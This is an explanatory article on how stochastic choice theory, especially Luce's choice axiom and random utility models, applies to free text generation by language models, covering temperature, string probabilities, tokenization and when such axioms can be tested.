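# Free text generation as choice from an unlimited menu of answers

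## What are a menu, a choice axiom and a language model's sample?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every way the text might continue. A chatbot uses such a model to answer a question by drawing the continuation bit by bit according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. When the question is open, such as "Which French city should I visit?", and nobody supplies a list of permitted answers, this is usually called free text generation.

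Economists and mathematical psychologists have long studied a similar variation in people, who do not always pick the same option when they face the same choice on different days. Stochastic choice theory describes this variation with probabilities. Its best-known conditions, or axioms, concern short, explicit lists of options, such as three dishes or two investments. It is not obvious that these axioms apply to a language model, whose options are all the texts it could write, and much of the difficulty lies in defining the terms used in choice theory and for language models.

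### Menus and choice probabilities

A menu is the set of alternatives from which someone picks one on a given occasion. A diner who can order soup, salad or pasta faces the menu {soup, salad, pasta}. If the kitchen runs out of pasta, the diner faces a different menu, {soup, salad}. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the classical theory in its modern form. In this theory, every menu is finite and non-empty, though the set of all alternatives may be infinite.

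A stochastic choice function gives, for each menu in a collection, the probability of choosing each alternative in it. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) write P(a, M) for the probability of choosing a from the menu M. Within each menu, these probabilities add up to one. They call the collection of menus an experiment, since in practice an experimenter decides which menus to offer and records how often people choose each alternative.

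The stochastic choice function takes two inputs, the alternative and the menu. Its definition doesn't restrict how the probabilities for one menu relate to those for another, so any such restriction has to come from axioms. For example, a diner could order soup one time in five from the full menu and nine times in ten once the pasta is gone, and these probabilities would still fit the definition.

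### Luce's choice axiom

The most famous of these ties is due to the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the late 1950s. Take a menu A and a smaller menu B inside it. Luce's choice axiom is the condition that, for every alternative a in B,

P(a, A) = P(a, B) × P(B, A),

where P(B, A) is the chance that a choice from A lands somewhere in B. Choosing from the large menu is then as if the diner first settled on the part B and afterwards chose within it.

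Suppose the diner orders soup, salad and pasta with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The chance of ordering soup or salad is 0.5. If the axiom holds, the diner must order soup from {soup, salad} with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and salad with probability 0.6. This calculation is called conditioning, which means restricting a distribution to a subset and dividing by the subset's total probability. It works for any diner, but the axiom adds the factual claim that a diner offered only soup and salad would order them at those rates. A diner who instead ordered each half the time would violate the axiom.

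The axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on what else is on the menu. In the full menu the odds of soup against salad are 0.2 to 0.3, or two to three, and they stay the same without the pasta. Dividing the axiom for a by the axiom for b, with the same A and B, cancels the factor P(B, A) and gives IIA. Conversely, if the odds are constant, P(a, A)/P(a, B) is the same number for every a in B, and summing over B shows that this number is P(B, A), which gives the axiom.

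Before Luce, the economist Kenneth Arrow had made the name IIA famous for a condition without probabilities. Under Arrow's condition, if a chooser would take a from a long list, removing other items does not change the choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call Luce's version "Odds Independence" to distinguish the two. They prove that a choice rule obeys Luce's axiom exactly when the alternatives with a nonzero probability are the best ones on the menu according to some fixed preference, in Arrow's sense, and the probabilities among those best ones follow from each other by conditioning.

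### Luce's theorem

If no alternative ever has probability zero, the axiom fixes the form of the whole choice function. Luce's theorem states that positive choice probabilities obey the axiom if and only if there is a positive number v(a) for each alternative such that, in every menu A,

P(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all b in A).

The number v(a) is the Luce weight of a. To sketch the proof, we give any one alternative, say soup, a weight of 1. The weight of every other alternative is its odds against soup when the diner chooses between those two alone, such as 1.5 for salad and 2.5 for pasta. By IIA, the same odds hold in every menu that contains soup, so the odds of salad against pasta in those menus are 1.5 to 2.5. By IIA again, the odds of salad against pasta are the same in menus without soup. Since the probabilities in a menu must add up to one, their ratios determine them, and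 the formula follows.

Doubling every weight, to 2, 3 and 5, changes no probability. Weights therefore have no natural unit. Only their ratios carry information.

One list of three weights accounts for the diner's choices from the full menu and from each of the three pairs, and this simplicity explains much of the rule's popularity. Luce's argument assumes that the probabilities are known for all menus, but experiments seldom supply them all. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm worked out what can still be tested when some are missing. In one of their examples, the data cover only {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. None of these menus contains another, so the axiom as Luce wrote it can't be tested by comparing them. The data can still contradict the rule, however. If people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, the rule implies that a has a larger weight than b, so it fails if they choose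 b more often than a from {a, b, c}.

### Random utility

Choice probabilities can also come from a random utility model. In this model, each alternative's utility has a fixed part and a random part that is redrawn on every occasion, and the chooser takes the alternative with the highest utility. The diner may like pasta best on the whole and still order soup on a cold evening.

Random utility models need not satisfy Luce's axiom. They do satisfy a weaker condition if the random draws do not depend on the menu. Adding a dish can then never raise the probability of choosing an old one, because an old dish that ranks first on the longer menu would also rank first on the shorter one. Only some noise distributions give Luce's rule. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a random utility model in 1927 that used the normal distribution, or bell curve. For choices between two things, its predictions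 are almost the same as Luce's.

The noise that gives an exact match has the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential or type I extreme value distribution, under which the chance of a draw no larger than x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let the utility of each alternative a be u(a) plus an independent Gumbel draw. Write v(a) for e^u(a), and V for the sum of these numbers over the menu. The chance that the utility of a rival b stays below some level x is then exp(−v(b)e^(−x)). Multiply these chances over all the rivals of a, and multiply the result by the density of a's own utility at x. The exponents add up, leaving

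v(a) e^(−x) exp(−V e^(−x)).

Integrating over every possible x gives v(a)/V, which is Luce's formula.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley and shows that only Gumbel noise works once the chooser faces menus of three as well as pairs, as long as the draws are independent and come from one common distribution. For pairs alone, some other distributions work just as well. Independence is a strong assumption when two alternatives are nearly identical, and the economist Gérard Debreu based a well-known objection to Luce's rule on such a case.

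### From tokens to strings

A language model works in tokens, which are short fragments of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that this term can mislead readers from economics, where "logit" refers to a model of the choice probabilities.

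The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If token i has logit z(i), its probability is

exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j in the vocabulary),

where T is a positive number known as the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service program with four possible next tokens: look up the order, pass the case to a human, ask for clarification, or refuse. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the first to 0.869, and doubling it lowers the first to 0.453. The scores stay the same throughout; temperature only stretches or shrinks the differences between them. As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, and a program that simply takes the top token at every step is using greedy decoding.

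After each draw the program appends the new token to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the longer text. Every step also includes the option of a special end-of-sequence token, which stops the process when drawn. The finished sequence, without that last token, is a string. By the chain rule, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability of stopping at the end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), gives a small example in which "The" has probability 0.04, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and stopping has probability 0.22 after "The best". The string "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Many papers leave out the last factor, but the product is then 0.0052, which is the probability that a text begins with "The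 best", whatever comes afterwards.

When there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it. The string distribution is the probability that a model, given a prompt, assigns in this way to each complete text it could produce. Free sampling means drawing one token after another from the model's probabilities until the end-of-sequence token appears, with no list of permitted answers. At temperature 1, and with no unlikely tokens excluded, free sampling produces each string with exactly its chain-rule probability.

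Changing the temperature can change which strings are most likely, because softmax normalizes the probabilities separately at each step. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. The three strings have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the string that starts with B is the most likely. At temperature 0.5, the first token is A with probability 0.69, and the strings have probabilities of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31. The string that starts with B is now the least likely, and greedy decoding would never produce it because it would always choose A first.

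### One formula, two kinds of option

Softmax computes token probabilities by Luce's rule, with v(i) = exp(z(i)/T) and the vocabulary as the menu. Choice theorists also use the name "softmax". In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) study it as a description of people who decide against a deadline. A noise parameter takes the place of temperature and shrinks as people get more time to think.

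The random utility model also applies to language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the logit as the fixed part of a token's utility and Gumbel noise multiplied by the temperature as the random part. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read off the fixed part, which an economist has to infer from a person's choices. Programmers can sample this way by adding a Gumbel draw to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the largest total. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) cites Luce's axiom to defend a softened variant, which uses the same noise but applies a softmax instead of picking the largest total, so that the model's next input is a weighted blend of several tokens.

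All this holds for the next token. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits and on the temperature, so deleting other tokens from the list while holding the logits fixed does not change those odds. But rewriting the prompt may change every logit, and Buchanan and Foster found that the odds shifted when they added a third, inferior option to a question.

The answer a person receives, though, is a whole string. Its probability is a product of many softmax values, each computed from a different text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of length 20. Following Luce's rule at every step does not by itself determine how the probabilities of complete answers change when somebody narrows the set of those answers.

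A small invented model illustrates the difference. It has only five possible replies to the question "Which French city should I visit?" A real model would give some probability to countless other replies, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

| Reply | Probability | City it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "Nice" | 0.20 | Nice |
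| "I'd go to Nice" | 0.15 | Nice |
| "Lille" | 0.10 | Lille |

Suppose each city name is a single token, and so is "I'd". The options at the first step are then four cities and "I'd", which in this model can only lead to Nice. If the options are complete replies, there are five, and the most likely is "Lyon", at 0.30. If the options are the cities recommended, there are four, and the most likely is Nice, at 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A researcher who ran the model a thousand times and counted exact wordings would most likely report Lyon as the favourite, while a colleague who counted cities in the same replies would most likely report Nice.

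## Does free sampling give every possible answer a probability?

The invented city model has only five replies, so it is easy to check that their probabilities add up to one. A real model has no limit on reply length, so it has infinitely many possible replies. Its next-token probabilities add up to one at each step, but this does not guarantee that the probabilities of all finished strings, which are products of those next-token probabilities, also add up to one.

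### Strings that never end

If there is a nonzero chance that the program never draws the end-of-sequence token, endless strings take up some of the probability, and the probabilities of the finite strings sum to less than one. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose first toss gives heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every later toss is also heads. After tails, each further step either shows tails again or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step sum to one, but all the finite sequences together have a probability of only one half.

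A language model is tight if its probabilities over finite strings sum to one, so that it almost surely stops. The coin game fails this test because it cannot end after heads. But a positive chance of stopping at every step is not enough either, as Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show with a model that has a single ordinary token, "a". After t copies of "a", it stops with probability

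1/(e^t + 1).

The stopping probabilities begin 0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 and keep shrinking. The chance that the program is still writing after four draws is 0.5 × 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.953, or about 0.307. All later factors are so close to one that the product never falls below about 0.298. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of about 0.702, and the endless string of a's has the remaining 0.298.

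A stopping probability can shrink towards zero without causing a leak, provided that it shrinks slowly. Suppose it is 1/(t + 1) at draw t, counting from one. The chance of still writing after n draws is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to n/(n + 1). Everything cancels except 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, so this model is tight. (Its average length is infinite all the same.)

Du and colleagues give a general condition that separates these two cases. Suppose that the stopping probability at draw t is at least f(t), whatever the text so far. If the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … is infinite, the model is tight. To see why, note that 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). The chance of getting through n draws without stopping is thus at most

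exp(−(f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))),

which goes to zero as the sum grows. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition uses the average stopping probability at each draw, taken over all texts that have got that far. A model is tight if and only if those averages have an infinite sum or one of them equals one. Computing them means summing over every possible text of a given length, so in practice the simpler test does most of the work.

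Du and colleagues prove that transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, are tight if they have a fixed number of layers. Each token enters the network as one of a finite set of vectors, and the layers transform and average these vectors, keeping them within fixed bounds however long the text gets. The logits therefore lie between some numbers −B and B. With V tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, softmax then makes the probability of stopping at least e^(−2B)/V at every step. The sum of these probabilities over endless steps is infinite, which is enough to make the model tight. Recurrent networks, an older design that updates one running state token by token, are also tight if the function that computes the state has bounded values. The leaking model with stopping probability 1/(e^t + 1) is a recurrent network whose state grows without limit.

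Replies can still be very long under the theorem. If the lower bound on stopping were one in a billion, the average reply could run to a billion tokens. In practice, operators cap the length of replies. The theorem also doesn't cover every way of generating text from the model. In another example by Du and colleagues, the text starts with "a". After each "a", the model writes another "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After each "b", it writes another "b" with probability 0.9 and stops otherwise. The model is tight, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, writes "a" for ever.

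### Why no finite string has probability zero

Every token with a finite logit has a positive softmax probability, because exponentials are positive. A finite string's probability is a product of finitely many of these probabilities, so it is positive too. This holds for "Lyon", a sonnet about Lyon and a page of random punctuation.

Positive probabilities matter because Luce's theorem assumes them. Infinitely many positive probabilities can add up to one, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. They cannot all be equal, and most strings must have extremely small probabilities. For example, a string of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10^(−60).

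In practice, some strings do have probability zero. Banning a token sets its logit to minus infinity, which gives every string containing that token probability zero. Top-k and nucleus truncation do the same to tokens that are unlikely at a given step. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds extremely small probabilities to zero.

### One text, many token sequences

So far we have treated a string as a sequence of tokens, but people read characters, and several token sequences can spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". A model with this vocabulary can produce the word "cab" as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or letter by letter. The probability of "cab" is the sum of the probabilities of these four sequences.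 Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, state the general rule that a text's probability is the total probability of all the token sequences that the decoder turns into that text.

Most researchers skip this sum and score only the canonical tokenisation of each text. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually has one fixed way of cutting each text, and this is the canonical one. Softmax also gives some probability to every other tokenisation, so the canonical probabilities of all texts can add up to less than one, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

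Computing the full sum is hard. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count more than 10^267 tokenisations of their abstract with the vocabulary of the language model Llama 2. They prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof represents the formula's variables as pieces of text with alternative tokenisations, so the number of solutions can be calculated from the text's probability. Even deciding whether some tokenisation has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. These results are for the worst case, and both problems may be much easier for ordinary models and texts.

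Measurements suggest that a text's canonical probability is often close to the sum over all its tokenisations. Chirkova and colleagues estimated this sum for two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, by sampling 30 tokenisations of each text. The logarithm of the estimate differed from the logarithm of the canonical probability by less than 0.5% on most of their data, and by about 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed White House speeches. A small percentage difference in the logarithm can still mean a large factor in the probability of a long text. The gap on the speeches was 0.0204 bits per character, which over 1,000 characters comes to about 20 bits, or a factor of more than a million. For a five-letter answer, the same gap per character gives a factor of only 1.07.

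Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, found a bigger gap. They measured bits per byte, which falls as the probability of the text rises. On the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, counting the other tokenisations lowered it from 0.76 to about 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B. Geh and colleagues, however, found no case in their question-answering data where the estimated sum was meaningfully above the canonical probability. The size of the gap for long passages is unsettled, because the studies used different models, texts and methods, and 4,000 bytes is a small sample.

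The canonical score is probably close enough for a short, common answer such as "Lyon", but it is less reliable for rare words. Geh and colleagues report that the model Gemma gives 0.518 of the probability of "tongueless" to the split "tongue" and "less", and 0.474 to the canonical "tong", "uel" and "ess". For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation has only 0.0004 of the total, so scoring it alone would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500.

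### Hidden reasoning and withheld probabilities

Many current models write out a long piece of reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only the answer or a summary of what came before it. The complete string then consists of a reasoning trace r followed by a final answer a. The probability of the answer is

P(a) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(a given r).

Suppose a model is asked to name a French city. With probability 0.6 it reasons about food, and then answers "Lyon" with probability 0.7. Otherwise it reasons about beaches, and then answers "Lyon" with probability 0.05. The overall probability of "Lyon" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. A researcher who reads the next-token probabilities where the answer begins will see 0.7 or 0.05, depending on the reasoning trace, not 0.44. Real traces can run to thousands of tokens, so there are too many possible traces to list every term in the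 sum.

The researcher can instead estimate the sum by sampling many traces and averaging the probability of "Lyon" after each one. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, study the general problem of averaging a quantity over all the strings a model could write. They call exact sums generally infeasible and improve on plain sampling by also using the next-token probabilities the model computes as it writes. In one experiment, they estimated how often a detector would recognise a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text. Their method cut the variance of the estimate by a median of 36%.

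Such methods need access that outsiders often lack. Companies that offer models over the internet commonly return only text, or the log-probabilities of only a few top tokens at each step. A complete list of log-probabilities would work as well as logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that both give the same result at every temperature, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. But a researcher who gets only text has to estimate probabilities by counting answers, and can't average P(a given r) either if the reasoning is hidden.

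### Temperature on tokens and temperature on strings

It is not obvious whether temperature should apply to each token or to the complete string. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) defines both versions. Token-level temperature, the usual kind, divides the logits by T at each step. String-level temperature raises the probability of each complete string to the power 1/T and then divides by the sum of these powers over all strings. This sum is always finite for T up to 1, because p^(1/T) is then no larger than p, but it may be infinite for T above 1.

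String-level temperature never changes which of two strings is more likely. Although token-level temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely at a given step, it can change the order of strings. It did so in the earlier example, where two strings start with A and have probability 0.3 each, and one starts with B and has probability 0.4. The table gives the probability of the string that starts with B.

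| Temperature | Token-level | String-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

As the temperature approaches zero, token-level sampling always starts with A, and string-level sampling always produces the string with B, which is the likeliest.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. At temperature 0.5, token-level sampling adds the probabilities of A's endings and then squares the total, which gives A a weight of (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36. String-level sampling squares each probability before adding, which gives A a weight of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. B's weight is 0.16 either way. Token-level temperature therefore favors a first token with many middling continuations over one with a single strong continuation.

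The same discrepancy appears in the probabilities of complete strings. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the token-level result as p(x)^(1/T) divided by the product of the normalising sums at each step. These sums depend on the text so far. In the example at temperature 0.5, the product is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 for the strings that start with A and 0.52 × 1 = 0.52 for the string that starts with B. String-level temperature would divide all three strings' values by the same number. Changing the temperature from step to step does not always remove the discrepancy. Two equally likely first tokens stay equally likely at every token-level temperature, but string-level temperature favours one over the other if one has a single ending and the other has two. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) uses a case of this kind to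 prove that no sequence of token-level temperatures can produce certain string-level distributions.

Mattei and Loureiro argue that raising a language model's temperature, a common way to get more varied answers, doesn't always work. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9 and a hundred equally likely endings, or B, with probability 0.1 and one ending. Doubling the token-level temperature lowers A to 0.75 and raises B to 0.25. The first token becomes more varied, but the one string that starts with B now appears in a quarter of replies instead of a tenth. The entropy of whole strings, which measures how evenly probability is spread across them, falls from about 6.4 bits to 5.8.

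Programs use the token-level version because it takes little computation. The string-level version needs a sum over all strings, and finding the most likely string is NP-hard. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* proposes to avoid the sum by rejection sampling, which draws strings freely and discards most of them. In the simplest form, at temperature 0.5, the program would keep each string with a probability equal to the model's probability of generating it. For a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the chance of keeping it is less than one in 10^30.

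Karan and Du use an approximation in which a program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule based on the probabilities of both versions. On mathematics, coding and science questions, this made models without extra training almost as accurate as models trained further by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the existing samplers do not reproduce the string-level distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computing. Good scores on such questions are therefore not evidence that the answers followed that distribution.

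### Which distribution is the model's choice?

For a stochastic choice function, the relevant distribution is the one that actually produces the answers. Once the prompt, the temperature, any truncation and the length limit are fixed, every complete answer has a definite probability. It is the product of the adjusted next-token probabilities, summed over the token sequences and hidden reasoning traces that end in that answer. At temperature 1, with no truncation and no length limit, this matches what the string distribution implies for the visible answers. At any other temperature, it generally differs from that distribution, and usually also from the one obtained by applying the temperature to whole strings.

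Temperature 1 is arguably the model's own setting, since training fits the probabilities to text at that temperature and an operator picks any other temperature later. This is a good reason to run experiments at temperature 1. But answers sampled at 0.5 are still drawn from different probabilities than answers sampled at 1, so a researcher who changes the temperature between a long menu and a short one is comparing two different choice functions. Any apparent violation of Luce's axiom could then come from the change in temperature.

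In the five-reply city model, Nice is slightly more likely than Lyon at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature to 0.5 puts Lyon ahead, with a probability of 0.40 to Nice's 0.28.

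## Can one open-ended distribution obey or break a choice axiom?

For a fixed prompt and sampling settings, a language model gives each answer a single probability. In choice theory, these probabilities describe choices from one menu, which contains everything the model could write. Luce's axiom, P(a, A) = P(a, B) × P(B, A), links choices from a menu A to choices from a smaller menu B. If a researcher has data only for A, then B can only be A itself, and the axiom becomes P(a, A) = P(a, A) × 1, which every distribution satisfies. Menus with one item don't help, because that item has probability one by definition.

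### Any single distribution fits

Luce's rule asks for positive weights that reproduce the probabilities. The probabilities themselves will do:

Let v(a) = P(a, A) for every a in A.

Then v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all b in A) = P(a, A) / 1 = P(a, A).

The proof requires only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. In the five-reply city model, the weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A model with these weights reversed, or with randomly chosen positive weights that add up to one, would fit the rule equally well. A perfect fit on one prompt is therefore no evidence that a model follows Luce's rule.

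A single distribution is not evidence for a particular random utility model either. Gumbel noise reproduces any positive distribution if the fixed part of each answer's utility is the logarithm of its probability. On a single finite menu, normally distributed noise can also match any positive probabilities, given suitable fixed parts. Yellott needed menus of three as well as pairs to single out Gumbel noise.

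Asking the same question a million times gives more precise estimates of the probabilities, but still for only one menu. The steps within a reply don't add menus either, because the model picks from the same vocabulary at every step and only the preceding text differs. Luce's axiom allows "Lyon" to be twice as likely as "Paris" at the first token and half as likely at the tenth, because the axiom concerns changes in the menu.

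### Cycles of overlapping menus

Only some second menus make the rule testable. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm worked out which collections of menus allow choices that contradict Luce's rule, assuming finitely many alternatives. They look at overlapping sequences, which consist of alternatives a1, a2, …, a(n+1) and observed menus M1, …, Mn. Each alternative differs from the next and shares a menu with it, and people sometimes choose each of the two from that menu. If the last alternative is the same as the first, the sequence is an overlapping cycle.

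The General Product Rule requires that, for every overlapping cycle,

P(a1, M1) × P(a2, M2) × … × P(an, Mn) = P(a2, M1) × P(a3, M2) × … × P(a1, Mn).

The left side multiplies the probabilities of the choices that go around the cycle in one direction, and the right side does the same for the other direction. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that this condition holds if and only if the data fit Luce's rule. When some alternatives have probability zero, fitting the rule means that Luce's formula holds among the rest.

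The condition applies even to their four-alternative example, which Luce's original axiom cannot test. Let the menus be {Lyon, Paris, Nice}, {Lyon, Lille}, {Paris, Lille} and {Nice, Lille}. One overlapping cycle runs from Lyon to Paris in the first menu, from Paris to Lille in the third and from Lille back to Lyon in the second. Suppose a model picks Lyon over Lille with probability 0.75 and Paris over Lille with probability 0.6. From the menu of three it picks Lyon and Paris with probability 0.4 each and Nice with probability 0.2. The two products are then

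0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.12,

so the data contradict Luce's rule. Had the menu of three given 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, both products would have been 0.075. The pair {Nice, Lille} would still have provided a further test.

Data that follow Luce's rule satisfy the General Product Rule. When each probability is written as its weight divided by the total weight of its menu, both sides of the equation contain the same menu totals and the same weights in a different order. Conversely, if data satisfy the General Product Rule, we can find weights that fit Luce's rule by giving one alternative a weight of 1 and multiplying odds along a chain to each of the others. Any two chains to the same alternative give it the same weight, because going out along one and back along the other makes a cycle, to which the General Product Rule applies.

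Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *A stricter canon*, report a parallel theorem that lets the set of all alternatives be infinite, as long as each menu is finite. They also strengthen the General Product Rule to cover cycles with zero probabilities, which matters when a sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Suppose Lyon and Paris have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 in a long menu, but truncation gives them probabilities of 1 and 0 in a shorter one. The General Product Rule doesn't apply to this pair of menus, because Paris has probability zero in one of them. The stronger condition does apply and requires 0.30 × 0 to equal 0.25 × 1, so the data fail it. Data meet the stronger condition exactly when they fit Luce's formula and a fixed ranking determines which alternatives have any chance of being picked.

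With only one menu, every overlapping cycle stays inside that menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call such a cycle degenerate. For example, going from Lyon to Paris to Nice and back to Lyon in the five-reply model gives 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 on the left and 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 on the right. Both sides multiply the same three probabilities, so they would be equal whatever those probabilities were.

### Testing, measuring and predicting

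Alós-Ferrer and Mihm separate three things that an experimenter may want from a set of menus, including falsification and identification. Falsification means that some possible result would contradict the rule. This requires a cycle that uses at least two menus and doesn't repeat an alternative before returning to its start. Identification means finding all the Luce weights up to a common scale. A chain of overlapping menus between every pair of alternatives is enough for this. The table applies both criteria to some possible experiments with a language model.

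| Menus observed | Could the data contradict Luce's rule? | Whose weights can the researcher compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers only | No | All answers |
| {Lyon, Paris}, {Lyon, Nice}, {Lyon, Lille} | No | All four cities |
| {Lyon, Lille}, {Rome, Turin} | No | Only the two cities in each pair |
| Free answers and {Lyon, Lille} | Yes | All answers |

The second row is a star design, common in economics and psychology, in which the experimenter pairs one reference option with each of the others. Any three results from these pairs fit Luce's rule, but adding {Paris, Nice} would complete a cycle. In the third row, the researcher can multiply both weights in either pair by ten without changing any probability, so a weight of 3 for both Lyon and Rome would not mean that the two cities are equally attractive.

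Free answers identify the answers' weights as well as any choice data can, because all the answers are on one menu. In the five-reply model, "Lyon" must have three times the weight of "Lille" if Luce's rule holds, but the data cannot show whether the rule holds.

The third aim is prediction. Under Luce's rule, choice probabilities on one set of menus determine those on another if the first set includes every alternative in the new menus and connects any two that the new menus connect. A free distribution meets this condition for every finite menu made up of the model's own possible answers. From free probabilities of 0.30 for "Lyon" and 0.10 for "Lille", the rule predicts that a model restricted to those two answers would choose "Lyon" 75% of the time. Predictions in the other direction are far weaker, because choices between "Lyon" and "Lille" do not determine how often the model would say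 "Lyon" when it could also recommend Paris or Nice.

A single smaller menu with two answers on it is enough to test the General Product Rule on free answers. The two answers form a cycle, from the first to the second through one menu and back through the other, and the rule then reduces to IIA. However, the probabilities for the smaller menu have to come from the model's behaviour when given that menu.

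### Why conditioning always succeeds

It is tempting to get the smaller menu by calculation instead. A researcher can keep "Lyon" and "Lille", divide their free probabilities by 0.40, and obtain 0.75 and 0.25. The same step gives probabilities for any other set of answers, so one prompt seems to supply every menu at once. Moreover, the results always satisfy Luce's axiom. Write P(B) for the total free probability of a set B. If a is in B and B lies inside A, then

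P(a)/P(B) × P(B)/P(A) = P(a)/P(A).

The first factor is the probability of a given B, the second is the probability of B given A, and the right side is the probability of a given A. The equation is therefore Luce's axiom, and it holds because P(B) cancels. The same arithmetic works for other distributions, such as that of rainfall over the days of the year.

The calculation never uses the model's behaviour on the smaller menu. If the model were restricted to Lyon and Lille, it might pick each half the time, which would break the axiom, but conditioning would still give 75% for Lyon. Collecting 1,000 free answers and keeping only "Lyon" and "Lille" has the same problem. In the five-reply model, this leaves about 300 and 100 answers, but each is still a choice from the full menu.

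Fixing the first word of a model's reply doesn't test Luce's axiom, because the chain rule guarantees that the axiom will hold. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I'd" with probability 0.2 and then completes it as "I'd go to Nice" with probability 0.6, so the whole reply has probability 0.12. If a researcher types "I'd" at the start of the reply and lets the model continue, "I'd go to Nice" appears 60% of the time. This does restrict the menu to replies that begin with "I'd", and the axiom holds because 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. But it would hold whatever the logits were, because the program generates text from left to right and computes the same continuation probabilities whether the model or the researcher wrote the first word.

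### Luce's remark about Rényi

Luce himself noticed the link with conditional probability. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report his observation that, under his axiom, the choice probabilities for all menus form a conditional probability system in the sense of the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi. In the usual theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, there is one overall distribution, and conditional probabilities come from it by division. Rényi's theory of 1955 starts from the conditional probabilities instead. It has a distribution for each of many conditioning events and requires these distributions to agree with one another. For a set B inside a set A, and any set Y, the requirement is

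P(Y and B, given A) = P(Y, given B) × P(B, given A).

If Y is a single alternative in B, this is Luce's axiom with menus as the conditioning events.

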